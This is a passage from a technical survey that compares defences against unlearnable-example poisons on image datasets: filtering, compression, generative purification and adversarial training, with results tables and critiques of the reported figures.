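Only two of these fifteen results, both on CIFAR-100, look like a collapse. On CIFAR-10, the filter raised accuracy under LSP from 13.54% to 54.16%, a large improvement but still a poor result. Under error-minimising noise, accuracy rose only from 16.42% to 23.56%. Lower cut-offs work better on some datasets. With a cut-off of 0.2 on SVHN, accuracy exceeded 60% against most of the earlier poisons. But a trainer without clean images has no obvious way to choose the cut-off.

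Even the seven-point gain for error-minimising noise is uncertain. The undefended figures for this noise and LSP are identical to those in the papers that introduced them, so the comparison may mix different training runs. Elsewhere, Cai and colleagues give 10.16% rather than 16.42% for undefended error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10.

Their own high-pass test is further evidence against the claim. When they kept only frequencies above 0.5, clean data gave 92.30% accuracy, but error-minimising noise gave 10.46%. This class-wise pattern therefore works at high frequencies and, judging by the low-pass result, at low frequencies too. That agrees better with *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, which classifies both error-minimising noise and LSP as low-frequency.

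The result for LSP is harder to explain. Its flat blocks have most of their energy at low frequencies, yet the filter restored much more accuracy with LSP than with error-minimising noise. The network may rely on the sharp steps between blocks, which the filter smooths.

### Combining the filter with JPEG

Cai and colleagues also combined the filter with JPEG compression at different qualities. The last row is their own poison, FUSE.

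| CIFAR-10 training data | Neither (%) | Filter only (%) | Filter, JPEG 90 (%) | Filter, JPEG 70 (%) | Filter, JPEG 30 (%) | Filter, JPEG 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 90.41 | 87.90 | 87.25 | 85.05 | 82.24 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 23.56 | 25.48 | 62.01 | 76.37 | 81.93 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.16 | 57.48 | 68.17 | 81.59 | 82.03 |
| Provably Unlearnable Examples | 10.62 | 23.60 | 23.76 | 27.40 | 43.78 | 54.84 |
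| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.03 | 52.16 | 54.62 | 55.89 | 54.10 | 59.53 |
| Game-theoretic poison | 13.25 | 41.97 | 43.38 | 60.59 | 74.53 | 78.88 |
| FUSE | 9.41 | 10.13 | 10.98 | 18.90 | 31.60 | 54.56 |

At quality 10, error-minimising noise and LSP are both within 0.3 points of clean data compressed the same way. Compression has removed essentially all of the poison's effect, and the remaining loss of 12 points comes from damage to the pictures. LSP recovers even though its blocks should partly survive the rounding, possibly because strong compression creates its own steps at the borders of its 8 × 8 blocks, which could hide the steps in the poison.

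Projection is the better choice for these two poisons on CIFAR-10, where it gave about 90% on class-wise error-minimising noise and 88% on LSP. Compression has the advantage that a trainer doesn't need to find a pattern first, but at quality 10 it still leaves Provably Unlearnable Examples, which Cai and colleagues also list as class-wise, 27 points below clean data.

The ranking of poisons also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues found that LSP and their own linear poison remain comparatively effective under JPEG compression, but in the table LSP loses its effect at milder compression than error-minimising noise does. The extra low-pass filter may explain the difference.

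### Poisons designed to survive compression

A poisoner who expects compression can include it in the optimisation that produces the perturbation. JPEG's rounding step makes this difficult, because a tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value the same and so gives no gradient. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) uses a differentiable version of JPEG, which replaces rounding with a smooth approximation. In its experiments, ordinary JPEG at quality 75 raised accuracy on four poisons, including the paper's own, by 38% on average. Adding the differentiable version to the optimisation made the paper's poison much more resistant to JPEG, with no significant variation across quality settings.

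*When Priors Backfire* reports similar resistance for a poison aimed at networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy stayed near random guessing over a broad range of JPEG qualities, and the poison weakened only at quality 10, where compression visibly damages the pictures. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also tested poisons adapted to its treatments and concluded that they were not an ideal answer to compression. The newer results are more favourable to the poisoner, although heavy compression still weakens the poisons.

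### Class-specific blurring

Class-specific blurring needs different treatment because it multiplies frequencies instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. If an image has coefficients X(u, v) and the filter for its class has coefficients S_y(u, v), the blurred image has the coefficients

X(u, v) · S_y(u, v)

apart from effects at the borders and the final rescaling. Sadasivan and colleagues analyse a simple one-dimensional case, a filter with the weights a, 1 and a. It multiplies a wave of frequency θ by 1 + 2a cos θ, where θ is 0 for a flat image and π for one that alternates at every pixel. With a = 0.3, it multiplies the slowest waves by 1.6 and the fastest by 0.4. This is why the same filter changes a clear sky and a tiger so differently, and why subtraction and projection have no fixed vector to find.

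A trainer who knew the filter could undo it by dividing the coefficients by S_y wherever S_y isn't too close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the poisoner keeps the filters secret and deletes the clean images. They tried learning inverse filters during training, choosing those that raised the loss most, and reached between 38.48% and 46.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also tried a simpler method, blurring the training batches again with random filters, which gave 9.2% and 13.37%, worse than using no defence. A second blur multiplies the coefficients by another factor, so giving different classes the same second blur doesn't change the ratio between their original filters.

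The multiplication leaves a statistical trace. The logarithm of |X · S_y| is log |X| + log |S_y|, so averaging the logarithms over a class gives the average of log |X| plus the filter's log |S_y|. A trainer could compare these averages between classes to estimate how strongly each filter weakens each frequency. The estimate would be imperfect, because classes also differ naturally in fine detail, and it would not give the angles of the coefficients. None of the defences below uses this idea.

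### Sharpening and scrambling

Kim and Sandoval-Segura use a sharpening filter followed by a low-pass filter:

1. For each image, draw a 3 × 3 sharpening filter at random. The centre weight is about 2.5, the four weights beside it are about −0.375 each, and the corners are zero.
2. Convolve the image with this filter, which exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, the same kind that JPEG uses, to the whole image.
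4. Keep the lowest 30% of frequencies along each side, set the rest to zero and transform back. For a CIFAR-10 image this leaves less than a tenth of the coefficients.

Li and colleagues' method, COIN, scrambles the image locally instead. For every pixel, it draws random horizontal and vertical offsets of up to two pixels each, then interpolates a new value from the four pixels around the offset position. This disrupts regular patterns in the image, so the blur in one cat picture no longer matches the blur in the next.

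The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on blurred data:

| Treatment | Measured by | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | 100-class ImageNet subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 23.25 | 17.33 | 2.68 |
| Random sharpening | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 29.01 | 27.27 | 6.34 |
| Low-pass filter | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 37.48 | 21.06 | 40.84 |
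| Fixed sharpening and filter | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 72.60 | 50.87 | 42.58 |
| Random sharpening and filter | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 78.53 | 53.33 | 43.08 |
| None | Li and colleagues | 26.49 | 14.31 | 25.74 |
| Greyscale | Li and colleagues | 25.77 | 8.80 | 14.92 |
| JPEG | Li and colleagues | 45.10 | 33.62 | 30.10 |
| Adversarial training | Li and colleagues | 50.59 | 37.27 | 37.82 |
| COIN | Li and colleagues | 71.90 | 48.63 | 37.80 |

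(The best share of frequencies to keep varied. The filter alone worked best at 10% on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet experiments kept 5%.)

On CIFAR-10, combining sharpening and filtering helps a great deal, though each does little alone. A fixed sharpening filter reached 72.60%, and randomness, which gives images of the same class different filters, added only about six points. Kim and Sandoval-Segura nevertheless attribute the success to randomness.

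More likely, most of the gain comes from sharpening roughly undoing the blur at the frequencies that the low-pass filter keeps. For example, a blur with its large weight in the centre and the other eight weights at their average of 0.15 reduces the highest diagonal frequency in the kept range to 71% of its strength, after rescaling. The average sharpening filter multiplies that frequency by 1.62, which brings it to 115%. Outside the kept range the correction is much worse, with results as far off as 45% and 182%, but the low-pass filter deletes those frequencies. The correction is also poorer for blurs whose large weight is off centre, and randomness may help with these.

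On the ImageNet subset, the low-pass filter alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The best result, 43.08%, is far below the 81.76% for clean data. The filter itself probably causes part of that gap, because keeping 5% of the frequencies along each side of a 224 × 224 image leaves only about 11 × 11 coefficients per channel.

The two methods have not been compared directly. Sharpening with filtering achieved higher accuracy on all three datasets, but the experiments differed considerably, since undefended accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 2.68% in one and 25.74% in the other. COIN has been tested on a wider range of poisons. Li and colleagues created two more, one that blurs images only horizontally and one that blurs them only vertically, and COIN raised ResNet-18's accuracy on them from about 40% to 75%. It also raised accuracy from 16.8% to 81.1% on class-wise random noise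 and from 28.4% to 80.1% on the one-pixel shortcut. Both poisons depend on exact pixel positions, which COIN's random offsets disturb.

### How FUSE covers all frequencies

FUSE, the poison from Cai and colleagues, aims to leave a trainer no safe band of frequencies to keep. A small generator network takes an image and produces a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Cai and colleagues train it together with a classifier so that the perturbed images give a low training loss, as in error-minimising noise. They add three further elements:

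- **Random masking.** At each training step, they delete a randomly chosen band of frequencies from the perturbed image. The generator has to produce a perturbation that still lowers the loss using the frequencies that remain.
- **An entropy term.** Let P(u, v) be the share of the perturbation's energy at one frequency. The generator also tries to increase −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v), which is largest when every frequency has the same share.
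- **Guidance between bands.** They split the image into low and high frequencies and train the generator so that the classifier's prediction from the low band agrees with its prediction from the high band. Another term keeps the visible distortion of the two bands similar.

Masking contributes most to FUSE's resistance to filtering. A classifier trained on filtered FUSE data reached 10.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all components in place, 15.13% without the entropy term, 17.00% without the guidance, and 57.35% without masking.

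FUSE is sample-wise in the sense used here, although the paper calls it class-wise. Its resistance to projection therefore doesn't show that a fixed pattern per class could resist projection too.

### FUSE against each defence

Cai and colleagues report the following accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. D-VAE is a generative model that separates perturbations from images, and Cutout, CutMix and Mixup are data augmentation methods.

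| Defence | Clean data (%) | FUSE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 9.41 |
| Low-pass filter | 90.41 | 10.13 |
| Cutout | 95.10 | 10.13 |
| Orthogonal projection | 90.16 | 10.50 |
| Adversarial training | 84.99 | 10.80 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 12.23 |
| CutMix | 95.50 | 13.09 |
| Mixup | 95.01 | 14.35 |
| Augmentation with adversarial noise, from Zhu and colleagues | 92.76 | 25.07 |
| Low-pass filter with JPEG at quality 10 | 82.24 | 54.56 |

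The paper says accuracy with FUSE stays near random guessing across a wide range of JPEG qualities. Its figures support this at quality 80 and above, where accuracy is below 13%, but accuracy is 25.41% at quality 50 and more than five times the rate of random guessing at quality 10. The description is more accurate for the 100-class ImageNet subset, where accuracy with FUSE stayed below 10% at every quality, while clean data gave 54% to 63%.

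The most surprising result is adversarial training's accuracy of 10.80% against FUSE. FUSE changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, so adversarial training with that budget searches a region around each poisoned image that contains the clean original. If the loss is low throughout the region, it is low on the clean image too. The low accuracy suggests that training failed to reach a low loss, that the search missed points with high loss, or that the budget was smaller than 8/255. In the same comparison, adversarial training reached more than 83% accuracy against every older poison except the one-pixel shortcut.

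Several of those comparison figures come from earlier work. They include the projection results, which are from 2023, and the results for clean data, error-minimising noise and LSP under augmentation and adversarial training, which match those in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* exactly. The comparison also mixes two versions of error-minimising noise. Cai and colleagues describe theirs as class-wise, but the projection figure they give for it, 65.17%, is the 2023 result for the sample-wise version.

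These problems affect the baselines more than FUSE, whose results are new. No independent group appears to have published a test of FUSE, so the evidence for its near-total resistance to projection, D-VAE and adversarial training comes from one set of experiments.

Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the damage from poisoning. Cai and colleagues took CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and fine-tuned its last visual layers on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 79.21% before fine-tuning, 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 86.24% after fine-tuning on data poisoned with FUSE, so it still gained seven points from the poisoned images.

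## Generative models that separate the perturbation from the image

A generative model learns what images look like, so in principle it can keep the image and remove the perturbation, whereas a low-pass filter removes the same frequencies from every image. Trainers have used variational autoencoders and diffusion models. A variational autoencoder compresses each image and rebuilds it, and it can learn from the poisoned data alone. A diffusion model adds noise to each image and then removes the noise, and it normally has to learn from clean images first.

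### What the rate term limits

An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder that turns an image x into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image x̂. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each number in the code a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and the network draws the number at random from that normal distribution. The version in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* minimises

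‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(R, R_target)

where R = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

The rate R measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When every μ_j is 0 and every σ_j is 1, the rate is zero, and the code is pure noise that carries no information about the image. To send any detail, the encoder has to move the means or shrink the standard deviations, and both raise R. The rate therefore limits how much information about the image can reach the decoder.

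The paper's targets for CIFAR-10 are 1.0 and 3.0. These are presumably averages over parts of the code, because 3 nats (about 4 bits) could not describe a whole photograph. Lower targets removed more of the poison, until they removed too much of the picture. For the same overall change to the images, the autoencoder gave higher accuracy than JPEG compression.

### Why a strong poison should be expensive to encode

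The paper's explanation starts from the formula for the best linear weights, which divides the difference between class means by the variance within a class. A strong poison therefore moves the classes far apart and varies little within each one. Since the perturbation has to stay invisible, the poisoner can't increase the distance much and relies on low variation.

Take one feature whose mean is −δ in one class and +δ in the other, with standard deviation σ within each class, and let r = δ/σ. After rescaling the feature to mean 0 and variance 1, its divergence from a standard normal distribution satisfies

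½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 ≤ KL ≤ ½ ln(1 + r²)

and it grows with r. At r = 1 the divergence is at most 0.35 nats. At r = 10 it is between 1.6 and 2.3, and at r = 100 between 3.9 and 4.6. If the rate limit allows a divergence of only ε per feature, weakly predictive features can pass unchanged, but the encoder has to squeeze strongly predictive ones until r is smaller. The shortcut should then lose its advantage first.

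### Whether the argument fits a class-wise poison

An additive class-wise perturbation is identical in every image of a class, so σ = 0 and r is infinite, which makes both bounds infinite. The theorem therefore seems to imply that no finite rate could carry the pattern.

That conclusion doesn't hold, because the encoder can add its own noise. Suppose it marks the two classes with code means −m and +m and standard deviation s, where m² + s² = 1. The formula for R then gives ½ ln(1 + (m/s)²). This has the same form as the theorem's upper bound, but the encoder sets the ratio m/s. At a ratio of 3, R is 1.15 nats and the decoder can identify the class 99.9% of the time. It can then redraw the pattern exactly.

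A class-wise pattern is among the parts of an image that take the least information to encode. Poisoned CIFAR-10 has ten patterns, one per class, so identifying the right one takes at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats. For random ±8/255 noise, reconstructing the pattern reduces the squared error by almost 3, far more than using the same 2.3 nats for picture detail would, so an ideal encoder would keep the poison.

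The paper's encoder is not ideal in this sense. Its convolutional layers describe the image piece by piece, so it would probably have to encode the class again in each part of the picture. Fine noise therefore takes a lot of information to encode, but flat blocks of colour take little. The theorem describes poisons that vary within a class reasonably well, but it leads to the wrong conclusion for a pattern that is repeated exactly.

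### D-VAE step by step

The paper's full method, D-VAE, takes advantage of how little information a class-wise pattern contains. It adds a learned vector u_y for each class and a second decoder that predicts the perturbation p̂ from the sum of u_y and the image's latent code z. The trainer knows the labels, so the class vector does not add to the rate.

The trainer has no true perturbations to learn from. D-VAE uses the residual x − x̂ instead, because a tightly limited main decoder leaves most of the perturbation there. It therefore adds the term ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² to the loss. The procedure is:

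1. Train D-VAE on the poisoned images with a low rate target, so that the main decoder's images are blurry.
2. Subtract the predicted perturbation from every image.
3. Train a new D-VAE on the results with a higher target.
4. Subtract its predicted perturbations as well.
5. Pass the images through the second D-VAE again and keep the main decoder's reconstructions.
6. Train the classifier on these in the ordinary way.

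The trainer sets the two targets so that the reconstructions typically differ from the inputs by roughly 20/255 per pixel value in the first stage and about 8/255 to 10/255 in the second. This requires a rough idea of the perturbation's size but no clean images. Four other pairs of targets changed the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point.

Steps 2 and 4 are risky because they subtract something that depends on the label. Subtracting each class's average image failed this way, because it gave the images in each class a new shared pattern. D-VAE is less exposed to this risk because the main decoder has already accounted for most of the class's appearance before the second decoder receives the residual.

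### Accuracy and running time

The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy at the end of training. The last column is for a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, no defence (%) | CIFAR-10, D-VAE (%) | CIFAR-100, D-VAE (%) | ImageNet subset, D-VAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.57 | 93.29 | 70.72 | 76.78 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 22.03 | 88.95 | 65.10 | – |
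| LSP | 13.14 | 91.20 | 67.73 | 76.06 |
| Error-minimising noise | 12.26 | 91.42 | 68.79 | 74.80 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.43 | 86.38 | 68.52 | 72.56 |
| Error-maximising noise | 25.44 | 90.48 | 65.54 | 76.56 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 6.63 | 90.74 | 64.02 | – |
| Autoregressive | 12.50 | 91.77 | 63.73 | – |
| NTGA | 11.10 | 89.21 | – | – |

Only the one-pixel shortcut is strictly class-wise, and D-VAE did slightly better on it than projection did in the same experiments (86.46%). The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where projection reached only 30% to 35% on any poison. D-VAE also reached 86.43% on the enlarged version of LSP that had halved projection's accuracy.

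On one RTX 3090 graphics card, training D-VAE twice took 23 minutes and processing the images took less than two minutes. With classifier training included, the total was 41 minutes, less than a fifth of the time for adversarial training. Someone training several networks has to purify the data only once, whereas adversarial training takes extra time for each network.

### What each stage contributes

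The ablation removes stages of D-VAE, not the class vectors by themselves. It still gives a good idea of what the second decoder does, because two of the variants rely entirely on subtracting its predictions:

| Poison (CIFAR-10) | First subtraction only (%) | Both subtractions, no reconstruction (%) | Second stage only (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSP | 93.47 | 93.58 | 66.76 | 91.20 |
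| One-pixel shortcut | 41.57 | 66.39 | 51.71 | 88.95 |
| Error-minimising noise | 78.96 | 80.77 | 91.85 | 91.42 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.44 | 23.84 | 82.06 | 86.38 |
| Error-maximising noise | 21.12 | 23.02 | 90.97 | 90.48 |
| Autoregressive | 11.49 | 14.23 | 91.39 | 91.77 |

For LSP, whose perturbations are nearly identical within a class, a single subtraction brought accuracy to within about a point of clean training, and the final reconstruction lowered it by two points. For the autoregressive and error-maximising poisons, subtraction gave no useful improvement, and almost all of the accuracy gain came from the rate-limited reconstruction.

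In the third column, the second stage by itself was least effective on the one-pixel shortcut and LSP, the two poisons here that vary least within a class. The theorem predicts that the rate limit should suppress those two most easily. The paper attributes the difficulty to LSP's smooth blocks and the extreme value of the single pixel. That explanation is compatible with the view that repeated patterns of this kind take few bits to encode.

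The predicted perturbations work as poison themselves. Networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with these perturbations added scored between 9.6% and 28.6% on clean test images and at least 91.3% on the original poisoned images. But subtracting the perturbations doesn't always remove the poison, because a prediction can capture enough of a pattern for a network to learn it and still leave a learnable amount in the image. Networks trained with the predicted autoregressive perturbations scored 100% on the original poisoned set, yet subtracting those perturbations left accuracy near random guessing.

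### Mixed datasets

When only some of the training images are poisoned, the second decoder wrongly predicts perturbations for the clean ones too. The paper uses these predictions to detect the poisoned images. It adds the predicted perturbation to every image, trains a classifier on the results, and runs it on the original images. The classifier is much more accurate on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, so images it classifies correctly are treated as poisoned.

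When 20% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, this test found at least 99% of the poisoned images for each of four poisons. Judging from the reported precision and recall, it also flagged about 10% of clean images when the poison was error-minimising noise, 28% for LSP, 34% for the one-pixel shortcut and 55% for robust error-minimising noise. Iterative Filtering, from Yu and colleagues, missed most of the poisoned images at this ratio. False alarms matter less than misses here, because D-VAE does little damage to a clean image.

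After D-VAE purified the flagged images, accuracy on data with the one-pixel shortcut was between 92.13% and 93.29% at poison ratios from 20% to 80%.

A poisoner can also use D-VAE to generate perturbations. After training on 500 images with the one-pixel shortcut, 1% of CIFAR-10, it generated perturbations for the other 49,500. A classifier trained on the whole set reached 20.59% accuracy. D-VAE seems to need few examples to learn a class vector, which helps a trainer with a small dataset as much as a poisoner who wants to extend a small set of poisoned images.

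### Diffusion purification

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, introduced diffusion models as a defence against these poisons. Their method, AVATAR, mixes a poisoned image x̃ with random noise e:

x_t = √α_t · x̃ + √(1 − α_t) · e

The number α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. AVATAR stops adding noise at step 100, while the picture is still recognisable. A network trained on clean images then removes the noise one step at a time, and the trainer uses the resulting images as ordinary training data.

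With the standard schedule, the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 43/255, more than five times the usual perturbation budget. This noise hides the perturbation at any one pixel, but not across the whole image. A random ±8/255 pattern adds 3.02 to the score of a linear rule matched to it, while the noise changes that score by only about 0.30. The denoising network therefore has to remove much of the perturbation. It has learned which details belong in photographs, so it tends to replace an unfamiliar pattern with plausible image content.

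Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem, from which they conclude that larger perturbations need more noise and that a poison cannot be both invisible and effective. For an image with d values, the theorem requires

2 ln( (2‖δ‖² + 4d) / (μΔ) ) ≤ tβ_t ≤ μΔ / (4d)

and then bounds the expected squared error of the purified image by 2(μ + 1)Δ. Here β_t is the share of noise added at step t, Δ is the error that the process causes on a clean image, and μ is a constant. The theorem guarantees very little. The two inequalities can hold together only if μΔ is at least 2.8d, which makes the error bound more than 5.6d. Two images with values between −1 and 1, the usual range for diffusion models, can differ by at most 4d. The size of the perturbation hardly matters either, since ‖δ‖² is about 12 on that scale and 4d is 12,288. The case for AVATAR rests on its experiments.

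In those experiments, AVATAR worked well against most poisons. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached between 85.69% and 91.57% accuracy on six poisons, compared with 90.16% on purified clean data. Results on a 100-class ImageNet subset were more mixed, with 72.84% on error-minimising noise but 39.79% on the robust version. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested class-wise error-minimising noise at twice the usual budget on photos of 50 people. AVATAR restored recognition of those people using a diffusion model trained on a different collection of faces. It failed on LSP, whose large blocks stayed visible after denoising.

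AVATAR does much worse on the one-pixel shortcut. The D-VAE experiments, which used another group's implementation of AVATAR, measured 71.62% on CIFAR-10 and 44.24% on CIFAR-100. This is probably because the altered pixel can change by the full brightness range, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 on the same scale. The denoiser can distinguish such a pixel from noise and may rebuild a bright or dark spot there.

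### The need for clean images

AVATAR's main CIFAR-10 results use a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that a trainer who already had the whole clean training set would not need to purify the poisoned one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues had partly answered the objection that the defence needs clean images to train its diffusion model, by using models trained on other datasets. On seven CIFAR-10 poisons, purifying with a model trained on CIFAR-100 gave accuracies between 79.52% and 88.59%. A publicly available model trained on small ImageNet pictures gave between 82.97% and 90.61% on six poisons, within three points of the model trained on the matching dataset in each case. Someone training on everyday photographs can therefore download a suitable diffusion model. The objection is more serious for medical scans and other specialised images,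 for which a suitable public model may not exist. Training the diffusion model on poisoned data works poorly. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with error-maximising noise recovered only 35.09% accuracy on the same poison.

ECLIPSE reduces the requirement to a small clean set:

1. Take clean images equal to 4% of the training set, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and add four more copies of each.
2. Train a diffusion model on them from scratch.
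3. Add noise to each poisoned image up to step 100, then denoise it.
4. Convert the image to greyscale with probability 0.4.
5. Add light random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The method's last two steps, greyscale and light noise, were more effective without diffusion than diffusion was without them. ResNet-18's accuracy averaged over eight poisons was 60.18% with diffusion alone, 70.48% with greyscale and light noise, and 83.82% with all three. Against class-wise random noise, light noise alone gave 89.54%, better than the full method's 86.98%. The pattern is still in the data after such light noise, but the network evidently no longer learns to depend on it. Against LSP, however, light noise alone gave only 27.11%.

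The gains from copying the clean images, about one point on average and nearly five on one poison, are probably variation between runs. The algorithm draws images at random for a fixed number of training steps, so copies should make almost no difference. Doubling the clean set to 8% lowered the average to 80.75%, which is another reason to give small differences little weight.

Wang and colleagues also report very low accuracies for AVATAR, such as 27.45% on error-minimising noise, where Dolatabadi and colleagues measured 90.95%. All eight of their AVATAR figures are identical to those for ECLIPSE's diffusion step without its other two treatments. The comparison therefore seems to show how a diffusion model trained on only 2,000 clean images performs, not how well AVATAR works with a good one.

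### Later tests and poisons

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested ECLIPSE again in their study of dual-branch poisons. The table compares those results with the earlier ones for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second AVATAR column comes from the D-VAE experiments. The two ECLIPSE studies share a first author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Training data | AVATAR, original tests (%) | AVATAR, D-VAE experiments (%) | ECLIPSE, 2024 (%) | ECLIPSE, 2026 (%) |
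|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.16 | 89.61 | 90.43 | – |
| Class-wise random noise | – | – | 86.98 | 87.08 |
| One-pixel shortcut | – | 71.62 | – | 61.47 |
| Class-specific blurring | – | – | – | 34.18 |
| LSP | 85.69 | 81.15 | 84.58 | 84.58 |
| Error-minimising noise | 90.95 | 89.54 | 82.80 | 82.07 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 88.49 | 86.06 | 82.72 | 82.05 |
| Autoregressive | 91.57 | 89.64 | 87.32 | 87.16 |
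| Colour shift with individual noise | – | – | – | 57.49 |

In the same 2026 tests, projection scored about 89% on both class-wise random noise and the one-pixel shortcut. It did better than ECLIPSE on the noise and much better on the shortcut. ECLIPSE does better on poisons without a shared vector. Blurring defeats both defences. ECLIPSE's developers had expected this, because blurring has no limit on how far it changes a pixel.

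The last row is the dual-branch poison. A photograph of a cat still looks natural when it is slightly redder, so a denoiser is unlikely to correct the colour shift. Even so, ECLIPSE did better on this poison than any of the six other defences in the comparison.

*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by building the poison with a diffusion model. An encoder turns each image into a list of 512 numbers describing its overall content and a second code for its fine detail. The poisoner adjusts the list until a classifier's training loss is close to zero, then decodes the result into an image. The changes look like shifts in lighting or tone rather than random noise. Meerza and colleagues report that their poison resists several treatments better than earlier poisons do, and they name purification as one of their targets. Like FUSE, *DiffUE* computes a separate change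 for each image, so it does not show that a fixed class-wise pattern could survive purification.

### Costs compared with projection

Projection, D-VAE and AVATAR all ran on clean data in the D-VAE experiments. The ECLIPSE figure comes from its own developers.

| Treatment | Points lost on clean CIFAR-10 | Points lost on clean CIFAR-100 | Clean images needed | Extra computation for 50,000 images |
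|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 7.79 | 44.49 | None | One linear fit and one pass over the data |
| D-VAE | 1.28 | 6.89 | None | About 25 minutes |
| AVATAR | 4.96 | 16.52 | Enough to train a diffusion model, or a public model | 5 million denoising steps |
| ECLIPSE | 4.52 | – | 2,000 | Training a diffusion model, then 5 million denoising steps |

The generative methods also discard part of the image, but unlike projection, they don't choose that part by how well it predicts the label. D-VAE's output images differ from its inputs by about 10/255 per pixel value, a slightly larger change than the poison itself makes, yet accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 hardly falls. Most of what D-VAE discards is fine texture that a classifier doesn't need. AVATAR changes clean images by about 19/255 and lowers accuracy more.

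For an additive class-wise poison on CIFAR-10, projection is faster than D-VAE and about as accurate. With a hundred classes, D-VAE is well worth the extra 25 minutes. The main gap in the evidence for D-VAE is that its experiments do not include class-wise random noise or coloured regions, the poisons that projection handles best.

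## Training methods that resist the perturbation

A trainer can also leave the perturbation in the images and change the training so that the network gains little by relying on it. Adversarial training is the best-studied method of this kind, and it has a guarantee that covers most class-wise poisons.

### What adversarial training guarantees

Ordinary training minimises the loss on each image as it stands. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss nearby:

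(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖a‖∞ ≤ ρ of L( f(x′ᵢ + a; θ), yᵢ )

Here x′ᵢ is a poisoned image, a is a small change that the trainer adds, and ρ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. (The poison's own budget remains ε.) Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their pixels.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the total change to ρ.
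3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times, typically between three and ten.
4. Update the network on the changed images, using their original labels.

Researchers developed this method against adversarial examples at test time. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that it also limits what a poison can do. A poisoned image is x′ = x + δ, so the clean image is x′ − δ. If ρ is at least ε, the clean image lies inside the region that the trainer searches, and the worst loss in that region can't be lower than the loss on the clean image. Averaging over all images gives

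average loss on clean images ≤ average worst-case loss around poisoned images

The bound holds however the poisoner chose δ, but it is useful only if the network reaches a low worst-case loss, which is harder with a larger ρ. The gradient search may also miss the worst point, in which case the loss the trainer measures is too low to serve as a bound.

A small model from the same paper shows how the defence works. It has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and d weak features average +m and −m, all with normally distributed noise. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its average in the first class. Under adversarial training, the classifier first shrinks each average towards zero by ρ, so any feature whose average is smaller than ρ gets no weight.

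With noise of standard deviation 1, m = 0.01 and 10,000 weak features, a classifier trained on clean data is right 92.1% of the time. If the poisoner shifts each weak feature by 0.02, so that it points to the wrong class, accuracy falls to 50%. Adversarial training with ρ = 0.02 gives the weak features no weight and reaches 84.1%, the accuracy of the strong feature alone.

A class-wise pattern is a feature whose average is zero in clean data and s in poisoned data. By the same rule, its weight is zero if the budget ρ is at least s. With a smaller budget, the weight is s − ρ, so the shortcut is weaker but still present.

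### Results on class-wise poisons

Tao and colleagues tested three poisons that add one fixed pattern per class. The first pattern pushes a clean-trained network towards a wrong class, the second pushes it towards the correct class, and the third is random. ResNet-18 reached the following accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with both budgets at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean data (%) | Misleading pattern (%) | Helpful pattern (%) | Random pattern (%) |
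|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62 | 9.40 | 13.58 | 10.12 |
| Random noise added to each image | 94.26 | 10.52 | 14.37 | 27.56 |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.18 | 86.37 | 83.18 | 84.57 |
| GAIRAT | 81.90 | 82.05 | 82.81 | 82.28 |
| FAT | 87.43 | 84.39 | 84.22 | 87.78 |

GAIRAT gives more weight to images that are easy to push over a class boundary. FAT stops each search for an adversarial example soon after the network misclassifies the image. All three forms of adversarial training come within about three points of the accuracy they reach when trained on clean data, so most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the defence itself.

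Random noise of the same size hardly helps, because it rarely lines up with the pattern. ECLIPSE's light noise, which worked well against a random class-wise pattern, had nearly three times the standard deviation.

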